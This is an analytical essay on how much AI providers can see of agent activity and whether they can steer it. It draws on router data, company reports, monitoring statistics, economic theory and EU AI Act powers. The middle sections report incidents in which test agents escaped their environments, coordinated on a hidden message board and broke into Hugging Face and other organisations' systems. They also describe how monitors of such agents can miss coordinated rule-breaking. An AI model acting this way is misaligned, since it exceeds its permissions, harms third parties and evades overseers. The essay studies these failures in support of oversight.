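Some firms send their requests through a router, a service such as OpenRouter that passes them on to models from many companies. Routers can publish how many tokens go to each model. They can also see when a customer switches from one provider to another, whereas either provider alone would see only that customer's usage fall or rise.

A router could also sometimes follow a single job across providers. If the wholesaler's invoice agent used one company's model to read a bill and another's to check it for fraud, the router would handle both requests, though its privacy terms might prevent it from keeping the text.

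Router traffic isn't a random sample of AI use. It probably over-represents developers who want to compare models or find the cheapest one, while a bank with a direct contract with a provider has little reason to use a router. A model that handles a quarter of a router's tokens could therefore have a much larger or smaller share of AI use across the economy.

Public registries of tools that developers have published for agents offer a different kind of evidence. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. A researcher could count the tools that make payments and track how the number changes, without access to anyone's prompts. The count would include tools for downloaded models, whose use no provider can observe.

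But a published tool may have no users, and download counts don't show how often anyone runs it. Counts of published tools also leave out private ones, including the payment tool that the wholesaler's engineers wrote. A sudden increase in published payment tools would be good evidence that developers expect agents to handle money, but only weak evidence that agents already do.

### Figures that companies publish about themselves

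Anthropic and OpenAI each decide what to study about their own traffic and when to publish the results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Anthropic may also have reasons to avoid alarming people about their jobs, since alarm can lead to regulation. Readers therefore cannot predict which way a company's figures will err just from knowing that it has an interest in the results.

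A provider may influence its reports more through the questions it chooses than through the numbers, so a reader could accept every figure and still object to how the provider uses them. In *The Quiet Displacement*, Bohnsack criticises an Anthropic report on employment for starting with whether AI reduces jobs and then focusing much of the discussion on why organisations don't use more AI. Bohnsack thinks Anthropic has often taken the right positions on privacy and safety, but argues that mixing the two questions makes it easier to slide from evidence to recommendations.

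TechRadar suggests that Anthropic largely removed negative views of Claude and AI from its interview study. That seems doubtful, at least as a general charge, because by TechRadar's own account the study describes workers who fear surveillance, experts who resist and automations that companies abandon. A better-founded complaint is that the study includes no firms that stopped using Claude.

Anthropic's case for doing this research itself is that it has access outsiders lack. In its agenda for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic (2026) says it will use information available inside a frontier laboratory to study AI's effects and share what it learns with the public. Without that information, outsiders can't do the same work or tell whether Anthropic has withheld an unwelcome result.

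Both companies let people download some of the data behind their figures. Anthropic said it released the data for its September 2025 report so that researchers and policymakers could study AI's economic impact further. Outsiders can use such data to repeat calculations, try other assumptions and find arithmetic errors. They can't check whether Claude labelled a conversation correctly, because the published data don't include the conversations.

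Outside researchers chose the questions in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, which gave them somewhat more influence, but Anthropic still controlled the queries and the release of results. The Imperial College audit tested the privacy of those results, not their accuracy. Anthropic's *Economics* says the company also funds external research. Such funding can bring in new ideas and methods, but researchers who depend on a company for money or data may hesitate to criticise it.

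Financial reporting shows what stricter outside rules can add. When Anthropic sells through cloud platforms, it counts the full price as revenue, including the roughly 16 cents per dollar that the platforms keep. OpenAI told investors that this inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙's account of Reuters' reporting. Anthropic replied that accounting rules require it to report the full amount because it is the "principal" in these sales, meaning it sets the prices and is responsible for delivering the service.

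Outsiders can work out how much this dispute matters for coverage. If the platforms' fees were excluded, the share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue that came through Amazon and Google would be about 43% instead of 47%. Outsiders can also look up the accounting rule and judge whether Anthropic follows it. No such rule exists for usage figures, so one company could count an agent as supervised if a person approves each action, and another could do so if a person reads a weekly summary.

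Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) argues that official statistics are too slow and that AI laboratories, including Anthropic, should be required to report how customers deploy their systems. If a law set common definitions and required every large provider to report, a statistics office could add up the totals and cover far more activity than any one company can. The office could also ask an auditor to relabel a random sample where contracts allowed. To learn about agents running on downloaded models, it would still have to ask the firms that run them.

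## What providers noticed about agents they could fully record

A provider can fully record the agents it runs itself. No contract requires it to delete their output, no cloud platform holds the logs, and its staff can read any transcript. If missing records were the main reason providers know so little about agents as a group, Anthropic and OpenAI should know a great deal about their own agents.

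### A billion checked decisions

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to the Indian newspaper Mint's report on a company blog post, a monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system reads transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

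No published figure on customers' agents comes close to this coverage, but the block rate is still hard to interpret. A rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do. To find out which, someone would have to check a random sample of the decisions the monitor allowed. Anthropic can do that with its own agents, but privacy constraints prevented it from doing so in its study of customers' tool calls.

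Human reviewers receive only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Reading all of them, at half an hour each, would occupy 1,250 full-time staff, so software has to choose which ones people see. Suppose 500 of a week's flagged transcripts came from agents that were helping each other break a rule, and each looked only mildly suspicious. If the software picked 50 transcripts at random, the reviewers would have about a 22% chance of getting at least one of the 500. It actually picks the most serious cases, so they might get none. A reviewer who did get one would have little reason to suspect the other 499 unless something had compared them. Anthropic says its monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but the August figures don't show how often it has done so.

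Anthropic's October study of its own workforce is a better example of what complete records make possible. It found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that the researchers combined employment and AI usage records, surveys, calendars, company communications, hiring decisions and 17 interviews. A provider would have only the usage records for a customer's agents.

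With the rest, the researchers could compare the same employees' output before and after they started using coding agents, and found that it rose. They could also check whether colleagues later corrected or deleted the agents' code more often than code written by people, and found no difference on several such measures. They acknowledge that people with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to adopt agents.

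The six-to-one ratio is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic had very detailed records of its agents but had to guess how long its own staff worked. The researchers added up the running time of agents and sub-agents, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. If employees worked 50, the ratio would be 4.8 to one.

The study also shows that people have little attention to spare. Agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for someone to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". People this busy are unlikely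 to notice what someone else's agents are doing.

### From May to July at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. Although nobody at OpenAI had told them to, agents running on the two models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. *AI's agent containment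 problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and puts the number of agents in the thousands. The investigators' lower count is the better one to use because they worked from the transcripts.

OpenAI's technical report gives dates for both the activity and the company's responses.

| 2026 | Agents' activity | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
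| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for each other | No response recorded |
| Around 26 May | Agents reached the internet when they weren't supposed to | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Unusual activity on the research network | An alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test could continue |
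| 4–5 July | Heavy activity put an internal service out of action | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | No response recorded |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
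| 19 July | Further activity inside OpenAI's systems | A new alert, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | | OpenAI recognised that its agents were probably involved |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. Its systems had recorded the attack and nothing prohibited anyone at the company from reading the records, but nobody had put the information together.

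A team knew about the agents' message board in May, and the staff who responded to the June alert found it too. Yet OpenAI reports that, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. More logging might not have helped, because someone still needed to connect a note from May with an alert from June and ask what else the agents had been telling each other.

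OpenAI also needed another company's records to recognise the attack. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and that exchange. That is roughly how long OpenAI took to grasp that its agents were working together and what that could lead to. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and went unrecognised for nine days. OpenAI has no evidence that a separate episode on 26 May, which also involved Hugging Face accounts, was connected with the later breach.

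For the test, OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally run with, including software that reviews an agent's actions. This let it measure the models' full abilities but made trouble harder to catch. When OpenAI later ran the software on some of the transcripts, it flagged many of the dangerous actions, which suggests the company already had a tool that could have alerted it much earlier. But the result is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless runs the software would have flagged, and an alert would still have needed a better response than the one in June.

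### Searching old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the review covered more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had transcripts of all three incidents before it knew about any of them.

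That review missed a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems during a test, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* explains that the first search had skipped some transcripts, and that Anthropic found the fourth case while gathering material for METR.

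Each of the four incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone, in sessions with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Finding them did not require comparing hundreds of agents. The evidence of the January incident was in one long transcript, but it went unrecognised for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

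This is somewhat reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Anthropic would also need a different first filter to find out whether agents in different tests had left each other notes, since agents can exchange notes without using the internet.

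A provider can also keep transcripts but lack the labels that would make them easy to search. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for detecting weapons-related misuse did not run on conversations between its models and the outside contractors who give feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million of these exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. These were contractors' chats rather than agents' work, but they show the same problem. Anyone who later wanted to know whether a contractor had asked for dangerous help had to search the raw text.

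### How Anthropic found organised misuse

People who misuse a model have reasons to hide, but the companies' own agents mostly had none. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine of the cases involve propaganda, and three of those show how differently such operations can be discovered.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write daily material for a radio station that, according to outside investigators, the Wagner mercenary group had created. The prompts told Claude to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to remove the usual signs of machine-written text. Although these prompts were revealing, Anthropic first learned of the operation through a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project. It then opened an internal review and removed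 the account. Anthropic does not say when the operation began, so it is unclear how long it ran before the tip.

The second operation supplied about 70 fake news websites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The operators registered the sites over ten weeks in mid-2025. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination on 11 September, when the sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. By then, the network had been running for roughly two or three months.

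The network published at least 8,913 of those articles on the open internet, in about 20 languages. Claude wrote or rewrote material for it through a single account, using prompts that specified a fixed format and length. Anthropic had this content in some form, but the evidence of coordination it cites comes from the published pages, and shared web hosting helped it connect the sites to one operator. It may also have had internal signals it prefers not to disclose. Anthropic didn't disrupt the operation as soon as it recognized it. If the case falls within the period the report covers, at least eleven weeks passed before the disruption.

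Anthropic found the third operation through its own investigations. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. A program requested the material in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic reports at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions. Those minimums equal 100 batches, or an average of between three and four per account, so the activity on any one account might have looked like someone briefly trying out a script. Anthropic does not say how long the operation had run or which records connected the accounts, though identical batches would be an obvious thing to match.

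Account records can also point to the wrong person. One French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, which mixed the hacker's traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anyone counting activity by account would have attributed the hacker's work to those owners.

Very large operations can be just as hard to spot from one account's totals. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to a campaign linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's abilities by training models on Claude's answers. According to NDTV Profit (2026), the campaign used thousands of fraudulent accounts. If there were 5,000, each would have averaged about 330 exchanges a day over the three months, not much more than the wholesaler's invoice agent sent in March. To spot the campaign, someone would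 have to suspect that the accounts were connected and then add up their totals.

Anthropic can often see propaganda being written before it reaches an audience, but it acknowledges that it cannot see what happens once an operation is live. For that, it relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

### The cases that companies publish

In all of these cases, the provider had relevant records before it understood them, and something outside the company often prompted it to look again: Hugging Face's breach, OpenAI's disclosure, METR's review, a tip about a radio station. The cases show that a provider can hold records without recognising a pattern in them, but not how often this happens, because the companies chose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its threat report covers the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse.

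The delays are also a biased sample. A report can include a case only after someone has recognised it, so the average leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, however old they are. If Anthropic had published nothing more about the hacking tests after 30 July, the seven-month delay would be missing from the public record.

Companies can also limit what outsiders examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The published review by Wijk and colleagues lists a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period includes May, so the public account of the first warnings depends on OpenAI's own report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on that report to conclude that the company had missed several warning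 signs and failed to act on them, but outsiders can't tell whether there were more that the report left out.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would need broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and they could start only after someone had noticed the incident.

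## Does steering aggregate outcomes depend on this visibility?

OpenAI took weeks to understand what about 1,200 of its own agents were doing, so it may seem hopeless for a provider to influence what millions of customers' agents do together. The argument for that pessimism has three premises:

1. Steering an aggregate outcome requires knowing its present state and how it responds to the lever used, such as a price or a limit.
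2. For agent activity, that knowledge lies mainly in providers' records.
3. Contracts, privacy methods and the difficulty of grouping calls into sessions keep providers from extracting it.

Together, the three premises imply that providers' steering is uninformed and that providers can't tell whether it does more good than harm. The first premise is the most ambitious because it covers every kind of steering. A well-known theorem appears to support it.

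### What the regulator theorem proves

The theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. For example, suppose a provider's servers have ordinary days and rush days, and the provider can either accept all requests or slow them down. Accepting all requests gives a normal load on an ordinary day and an overload on a rush day. Slowing them gives a normal load on a rush day but leaves machines idle on an ordinary day.

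Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If one day in ten is a rush and the provider always accepts everything, the entropy is about 0.47 bits (using logarithms to base 2). If it slows requests on rush days only, the load is always normal and the entropy is zero.

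The theorem states that, among regulators that minimize the entropy of outcomes, the simplest always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. The regulator is a model in the sense that a mapping h: S → R links each of the system's states to one of the regulator's responses. To prove this, Conant and Ashby suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes meets one state with two responses that lead to different outcomes. Making the likelier outcome even more likely would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Each state must therefore lead to a single outcome, and if several responses produce that outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the rest.

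This is much too weak to support premise 1. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore doesn't establish the claim in Conant and Ashby's title.

The mapping can also be trivial. If the provider had a third setting, a queue that gave a normal load on both kinds of day, the simplest optimal regulator would use the queue every day, and the provider wouldn't need to know whether it was a rush day. If the servers were overloaded every day, the entropy of the outcome would also be zero, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result.

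The theorem also does not cover regulation that is merely good enough. Conant and Ashby describe how a cow's brain generates more heat when its blood temperature falls. This is error control, because the brain reacts only after the temperature has fallen. Usually the cow's skin senses cold air first, and its body responds before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior because it always leaves some variation, but it is still a form of regulation. Similarly, a provider could raise its prices whenever its servers became too busy, without finding out why.

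Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem, in which the regulator only has to keep things within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may again be trivial, so a provider could satisfy the theorem without any data on agents.

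*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares Conant and Ashby's theorem with a stricter result from engineering, the internal model principle. This principle holds that a controller can perfectly regulate against a given class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. Regulating agents perfectly may therefore require a detailed model of what their owners will do next, but no provider or government needs perfect regulation.

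### Levers that need little information

A provider can change all its customers' agents at once through rate limits, prices and the model's default behaviour, and it can predict some of the effects without studying any traffic.

Rate limits give the firmest guarantee because they cap the number of requests, whatever the agents are doing. If 50,000 accounts can each send at most 1,000 requests a minute, the provider will receive at most 50 million a minute from them. This protects the servers, but it slows a hospital's agent as much as a spammer's.

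Raising token prices will probably reduce use, but the size of the reduction is harder to predict. If a 1% price rise cuts use by 0.2%, a 10% rise cuts it by about 2%. If customers are ten times as sensitive, a 10% rise cuts use by about 20%. A provider that only wants to reduce use can raise prices without knowing how sensitive customers are, but one that needs a 10% reduction has to know this to choose the right increase.

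Defaults are different because the provider can learn a lot about them from experiments. It could give a model a hundred invented frost reports and check whether it over-orders, as the ten hazelnut agents did, then retrain it and test it again. None of this requires a customer's records. But the provider would learn less from these experiments about the people who use the model. If the new version asked for confirmation before every large order, some customers would instruct it not to ask, and the provider would need data on real use to know how many.

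### A cap on what agents may spend

How much that missing information matters depends on how precisely the provider wants to steer. Suppose that every day the agents running on a provider's models place a million orders, worth €76 million, without a person's approval:

- 900,000 orders of €20, worth €18 million;
- 90,000 orders of €200, worth €18 million;
- 10,000 orders of €4,000, worth €40 million.

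The provider wants to cut the daily total to €40 million or less, so it trains its model to ask for a person's approval before placing any order above a cap. All these figures are invented, including the responses in the table.

| Rule | Unapproved orders per day | Approvals per day |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | €76 million | 0 |
| €500 per order, if nobody adjusts | €36 million | 10,000 |
| €500 per order, if owners split half of the larger orders | €56 million | 5,000 |
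| €100 per order, same response | €47 million | 50,000 |
| €10 per order, same response | €38 million | 500,000 |
| €500 per supplier per day | €38 million | 9,500 |

With no data on how people respond, the provider might pick €500 because it is a round number. It could correctly promise that no single unapproved order would exceed €500. It might also expect the total to fall to €36 million. But if the owners of half the affected orders told their agents to split each €4,000 purchase into eight €500 orders, the total would fall only to €56 million.

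If the provider could observe the daily total but not the splitting, it could lower the cap and try again. At a cap of €100 the total is €47 million, and it stays there until the cap drops below €20 and starts to affect the smallest orders. At €10 the provider meets its target, but people then have to approve 500,000 orders a day. That would take more than 8,000 hours at one minute each, and many people would probably stop reading what they approve.

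Now suppose the provider first tries the €500 cap on a random sample of deployments and sees that many of their orders go to the same supplier on the same day. It then applies the cap to each customer's total spending per supplier per day, so splitting an order no longer helps. In this example, the smaller orders all go to different suppliers, and the owners of 5% of the large orders still avoid the cap by using several accounts. The total is €38 million, the same as with the €10 cap, but people need to approve only 9,500 orders.

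So the provider could reach its target by trial and error, but it would give up more than fifty times as many approvals. Premise 1 is false if "steering" includes setting a firm limit, pushing in a known direction or adjusting after each mistake. It is much closer to the truth if "steering" means hitting a target without greatly hindering harmless agents.

Even trial and error requires someone to measure the total. The better rule also needs a running total for each supplier, which the model doesn't have unless the customer's software includes it in the request. A bank could enforce such a rule more easily, since it already records payments by account.

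### Outcomes that other people record

Premise 2 leaves out how much people outside the provider can observe. Hazelnut traders would notice a 20% price rise within the week. Banks know whether a payment went through. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved.

These records can cover more agents than a provider's do, because a bank's customers may use several providers' models or models they run themselves. But a bank normally can't tell whether a clerk or an agent ordered a payment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to agents' requests, and a bank could read these identifiers. The paper also notes that companies whose services agents use can keep their own logs, which may reveal more about a service's effects than the agent operator's logs would.

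Outside evidence can arrive too late. If some kind of agent activity doubles every four weeks, a count from 12 weeks ago would be only an eighth of the current level. Market prices can move within minutes and banks can count payments daily, but employment statistics take longer. By the time they showed a fall in hiring, firms might have reorganised whole departments around agents, and changing the price of tokens would probably not reverse that.

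Providers' records can also contain early evidence of what caused an outcome. A bank that notices thousands of extra payments to one supplier might need days to find out why, while a provider that searched the requests behind those payments could find the same forged invoice in them. Much of the information about outcomes is outside providers' records, but those records may be the only place where some of the evidence about causes is collected together.

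### Hayek's argument and the reply

Some economists would reject any attempt to collect this knowledge centrally. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the facts an economy depends on exist only in pieces scattered among many people. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, for example, and an estate agent knows of a temporary opportunity. He thought such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians have to treat things that differ in place and quality as if they were the same.

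He also argued that people can coordinate without anyone collecting the facts. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it without being ordered to. Few of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

On this view, a provider shouldn't need to study purchasing agents, since higher prices will discourage excessive orders. That is a good argument against having the provider decide how many hazelnuts each firm should buy, but it doesn't help much with harms that have no price, such as agents sending a public complaints office more messages than it can handle. Hayek's mechanism also relies on people who know their own circumstances. If many firms hand their purchasing to one model, fewer of the decisions may reflect what is in each firm's warehouse.

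In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think advanced AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can write down knowledge that previously existed only in people's heads, and it lets one organisation process much more information than before. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb agrees that their framework draws attention to a real possibility that AI will centralise power.

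Agents' records partly support the reply. A shipping agent looking for cargo might include the size of the empty hold, the port and the sailing date in its prompt. The provider would then have the facts that Hayek thought a central authority couldn't collect, and it wouldn't need to group this ship with others.

But much would still be missing. The wholesaler's finance clerk may strike out a payment because the supplier's driver told her that half the pallets were damaged, and no prompt mentions the damage. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work* takes Hayek's argument to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle dispersed knowledge of this kind. It also raises the concern that the companies leading AI development are centralising information anyway.

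Privacy methods bring back part of Hayek's problem. A provider that sorts the shipping agent's session into a cluster called "arrange freight" and deletes the transcript loses the port and the date. The resulting count might help a government decide whether freight agents need rules, but it wouldn't help anyone fill the ship. Setting a spending cap is more like deciding on rules than filling a ship, because the provider in the example needed to know how often owners split their orders, not whether a particular firm should buy more printer paper.

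### Technical, contractual and chosen obstacles

Premise 3 groups together obstacles that have very different remedies. The provider in the spending-cap example would face all of these:

| Missing information | Kind of obstacle | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the payments went through | Technical | Data from banks or customers |
| Which orders one customer sent to the same supplier | Partly technical | Matching text, or a reference number from the customer |
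| Orders from customers with zero data retention | Contractual for stored text, unclear for counts | Customers' consent |
| Orders on Amazon Bedrock | Contractual, and built into how AWS runs the models | Counting by AWS or by customers |
| Orders through other providers or downloaded models | Outside the provider's reach | Other companies' data, or a survey |
| How owners respond to different caps | Mostly the provider's choice | A trial with customers who agree to it |

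For the last of these, the provider wouldn't need most of its customers. A trial covering 1% of the large orders would include 100 a day, or 3,000 in a month. If the decisions were independent, that would be enough to estimate the share that owners split to within about two percentage points. The true margin would be wider, because one firm may split all its orders in the same way. Firms that agree to a trial may also be less inclined to avoid the cap.

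Even so, a rough estimate would have exposed the problem with the €500 cap. To that extent premise 3 is false, because a provider could learn something useful about the response without breaking a contract or inventing a new privacy method. But the premise holds for the total across all customers, and even more clearly for the total across the economy.

An obstacle that comes from a company's choice can still be hard to remove. Many customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, and a provider that asked banks to join a spending trial might get the same reaction. Contracts also partly reflect companies' choices, since a provider decides whether to offer zero data retention.

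### The case against concentrated visibility

Customers have good reasons to resist this visibility, even if they trust a provider's staff. If the wholesaler's agent pays €4,180 for a delivery and a competitor's agent pays €3,900 for the same goods, a provider that could compare the two prices would know which supplier favours which buyer. It could also estimate what its own product was worth to each customer. If the invoice agent saved the wholesaler €2,000 a month and cost €300 in tokens, the provider would know it could probably charge far more before the wholesaler stopped using the agent.

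A provider with records from the whole economy could find the most profitable kinds of agent that customers had built and sell its own versions, or trade on orders that hadn't yet reached the market. Confidentiality terms can forbid this, but a customer would struggle to prove a breach, because a price rise or a new product can have many innocent explanations.

*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) accepts that bringing scattered information together can be valuable, but argues that it also makes decisions easier to centralise, which can lead to inequality and corruption. In later work, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that concentrated economic power can become concentrated political power. The concern therefore applies to a government that collects the same records as well as to a company.

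This is a strong argument against letting anyone browse every firm's transactions, but a weaker one against measuring particular totals. In the spending-cap trial, the provider needed the value of unapproved orders and the share that owners split. It could have discarded the names of buyers and suppliers after matching their orders. Customers' own systems could also add up the orders, as in the hazelnut example, so that the provider received only totals.

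A provider can also have power over its customers without knowing much about them. It can raise prices, tighten rate limits or change the model for everyone, and if it does so without data, its mistakes harm customers. For example, requiring 500,000 approvals a day because nobody noticed that owners were splitting orders would be a kind of abuse, even without surveillance.

### Advocates and opponents of more monitoring

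*Visibility into AI Agents* makes the most detailed case for observing agents across many deployments. It mainly argues that some harms become apparent only when someone combines information about several agents. For example, one agent that quickly moves money between institutions may be harmless, but vast numbers doing so together could overload servers or contribute to a stock market crash. Agents might also keep prices high together, and the paper suggests watching for unusually correlated price movements.

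It recommends three complementary measures:

- identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and in some cases which one;
- real-time monitoring, in which software flags problems as they happen and need not store what it reads;
- activity logs, which investigators can examine after an incident.

The paper focuses on companies that run agents or their models as a service, because they can already see the inputs and outputs. It suggests stricter monitoring for riskier agents, such as those that trade on financial markets, rather than asking everyone to collect everything. The paper leaves open how much visibility governments should require. It also notes that some effects may appear only after an agent has stopped running, so logs might have to be kept beyond that point, which would conflict with promises to delete them early.

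*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that both developers and regulators should prioritize visibility, because without it consumers are unlikely to trust agents with important tasks and policymakers can't be sure that agents operate safely and in the public interest. It adds that developers can design agents to keep detailed records automatically, which in some respects makes an agent's actions easier to examine than a human's.

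Microsoft asked the EU to limit requirements that providers monitor their models after release. Its position paper on the EU's draft code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argued that some of these requirements covered systems built by customers, raised significant privacy problems and could conflict with the obligations of highly regulated customers. Microsoft said providers should only have to receive reports from the firms that build and run those systems, investigate the reports and act where appropriate. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry in February 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

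Microsoft had a commercial interest in lighter duties, but customers' later objections to Anthropic's retention rule suggest that the conflict Microsoft described was real. The weakness of Microsoft's proposal is that customers can report only what they notice. If 500 firms each pay one forged invoice that looks genuine, the provider may receive no reports.

The code still expects signatories to use continuous monitoring and post-market surveillance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

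### What the European Commission can demand

Public authorities may be able to obtain information that providers don't publish. The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that the office has under the EU's AI Act and is meant to use in escalating order.

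The first is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires it to draw up, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies. It can also request information for the Act's scientific panel, if the panel gives good reasons and the access is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. The provider must supply what the Commission requests.

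The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

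The AI Office sent its first requests in August, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this was the first use of the new powers. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models once they are on the market. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

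The Commission didn't initially name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. The article also says that companies must report incidents to the EU immediately. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

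These powers are substantial, but a request has to relate to a provider's compliance or to the panel's work. The Commission could probably ask how a provider detects harmful behaviour across many agents, since that bears on the risks the Act requires some providers to manage. It would find it harder to justify requesting the number of orders that agents place for office supplies each week. Article 91 also doesn't make clear whether the Commission could require a provider to compile a figure it had never calculated, and a provider can't hand over prompts it has already deleted.

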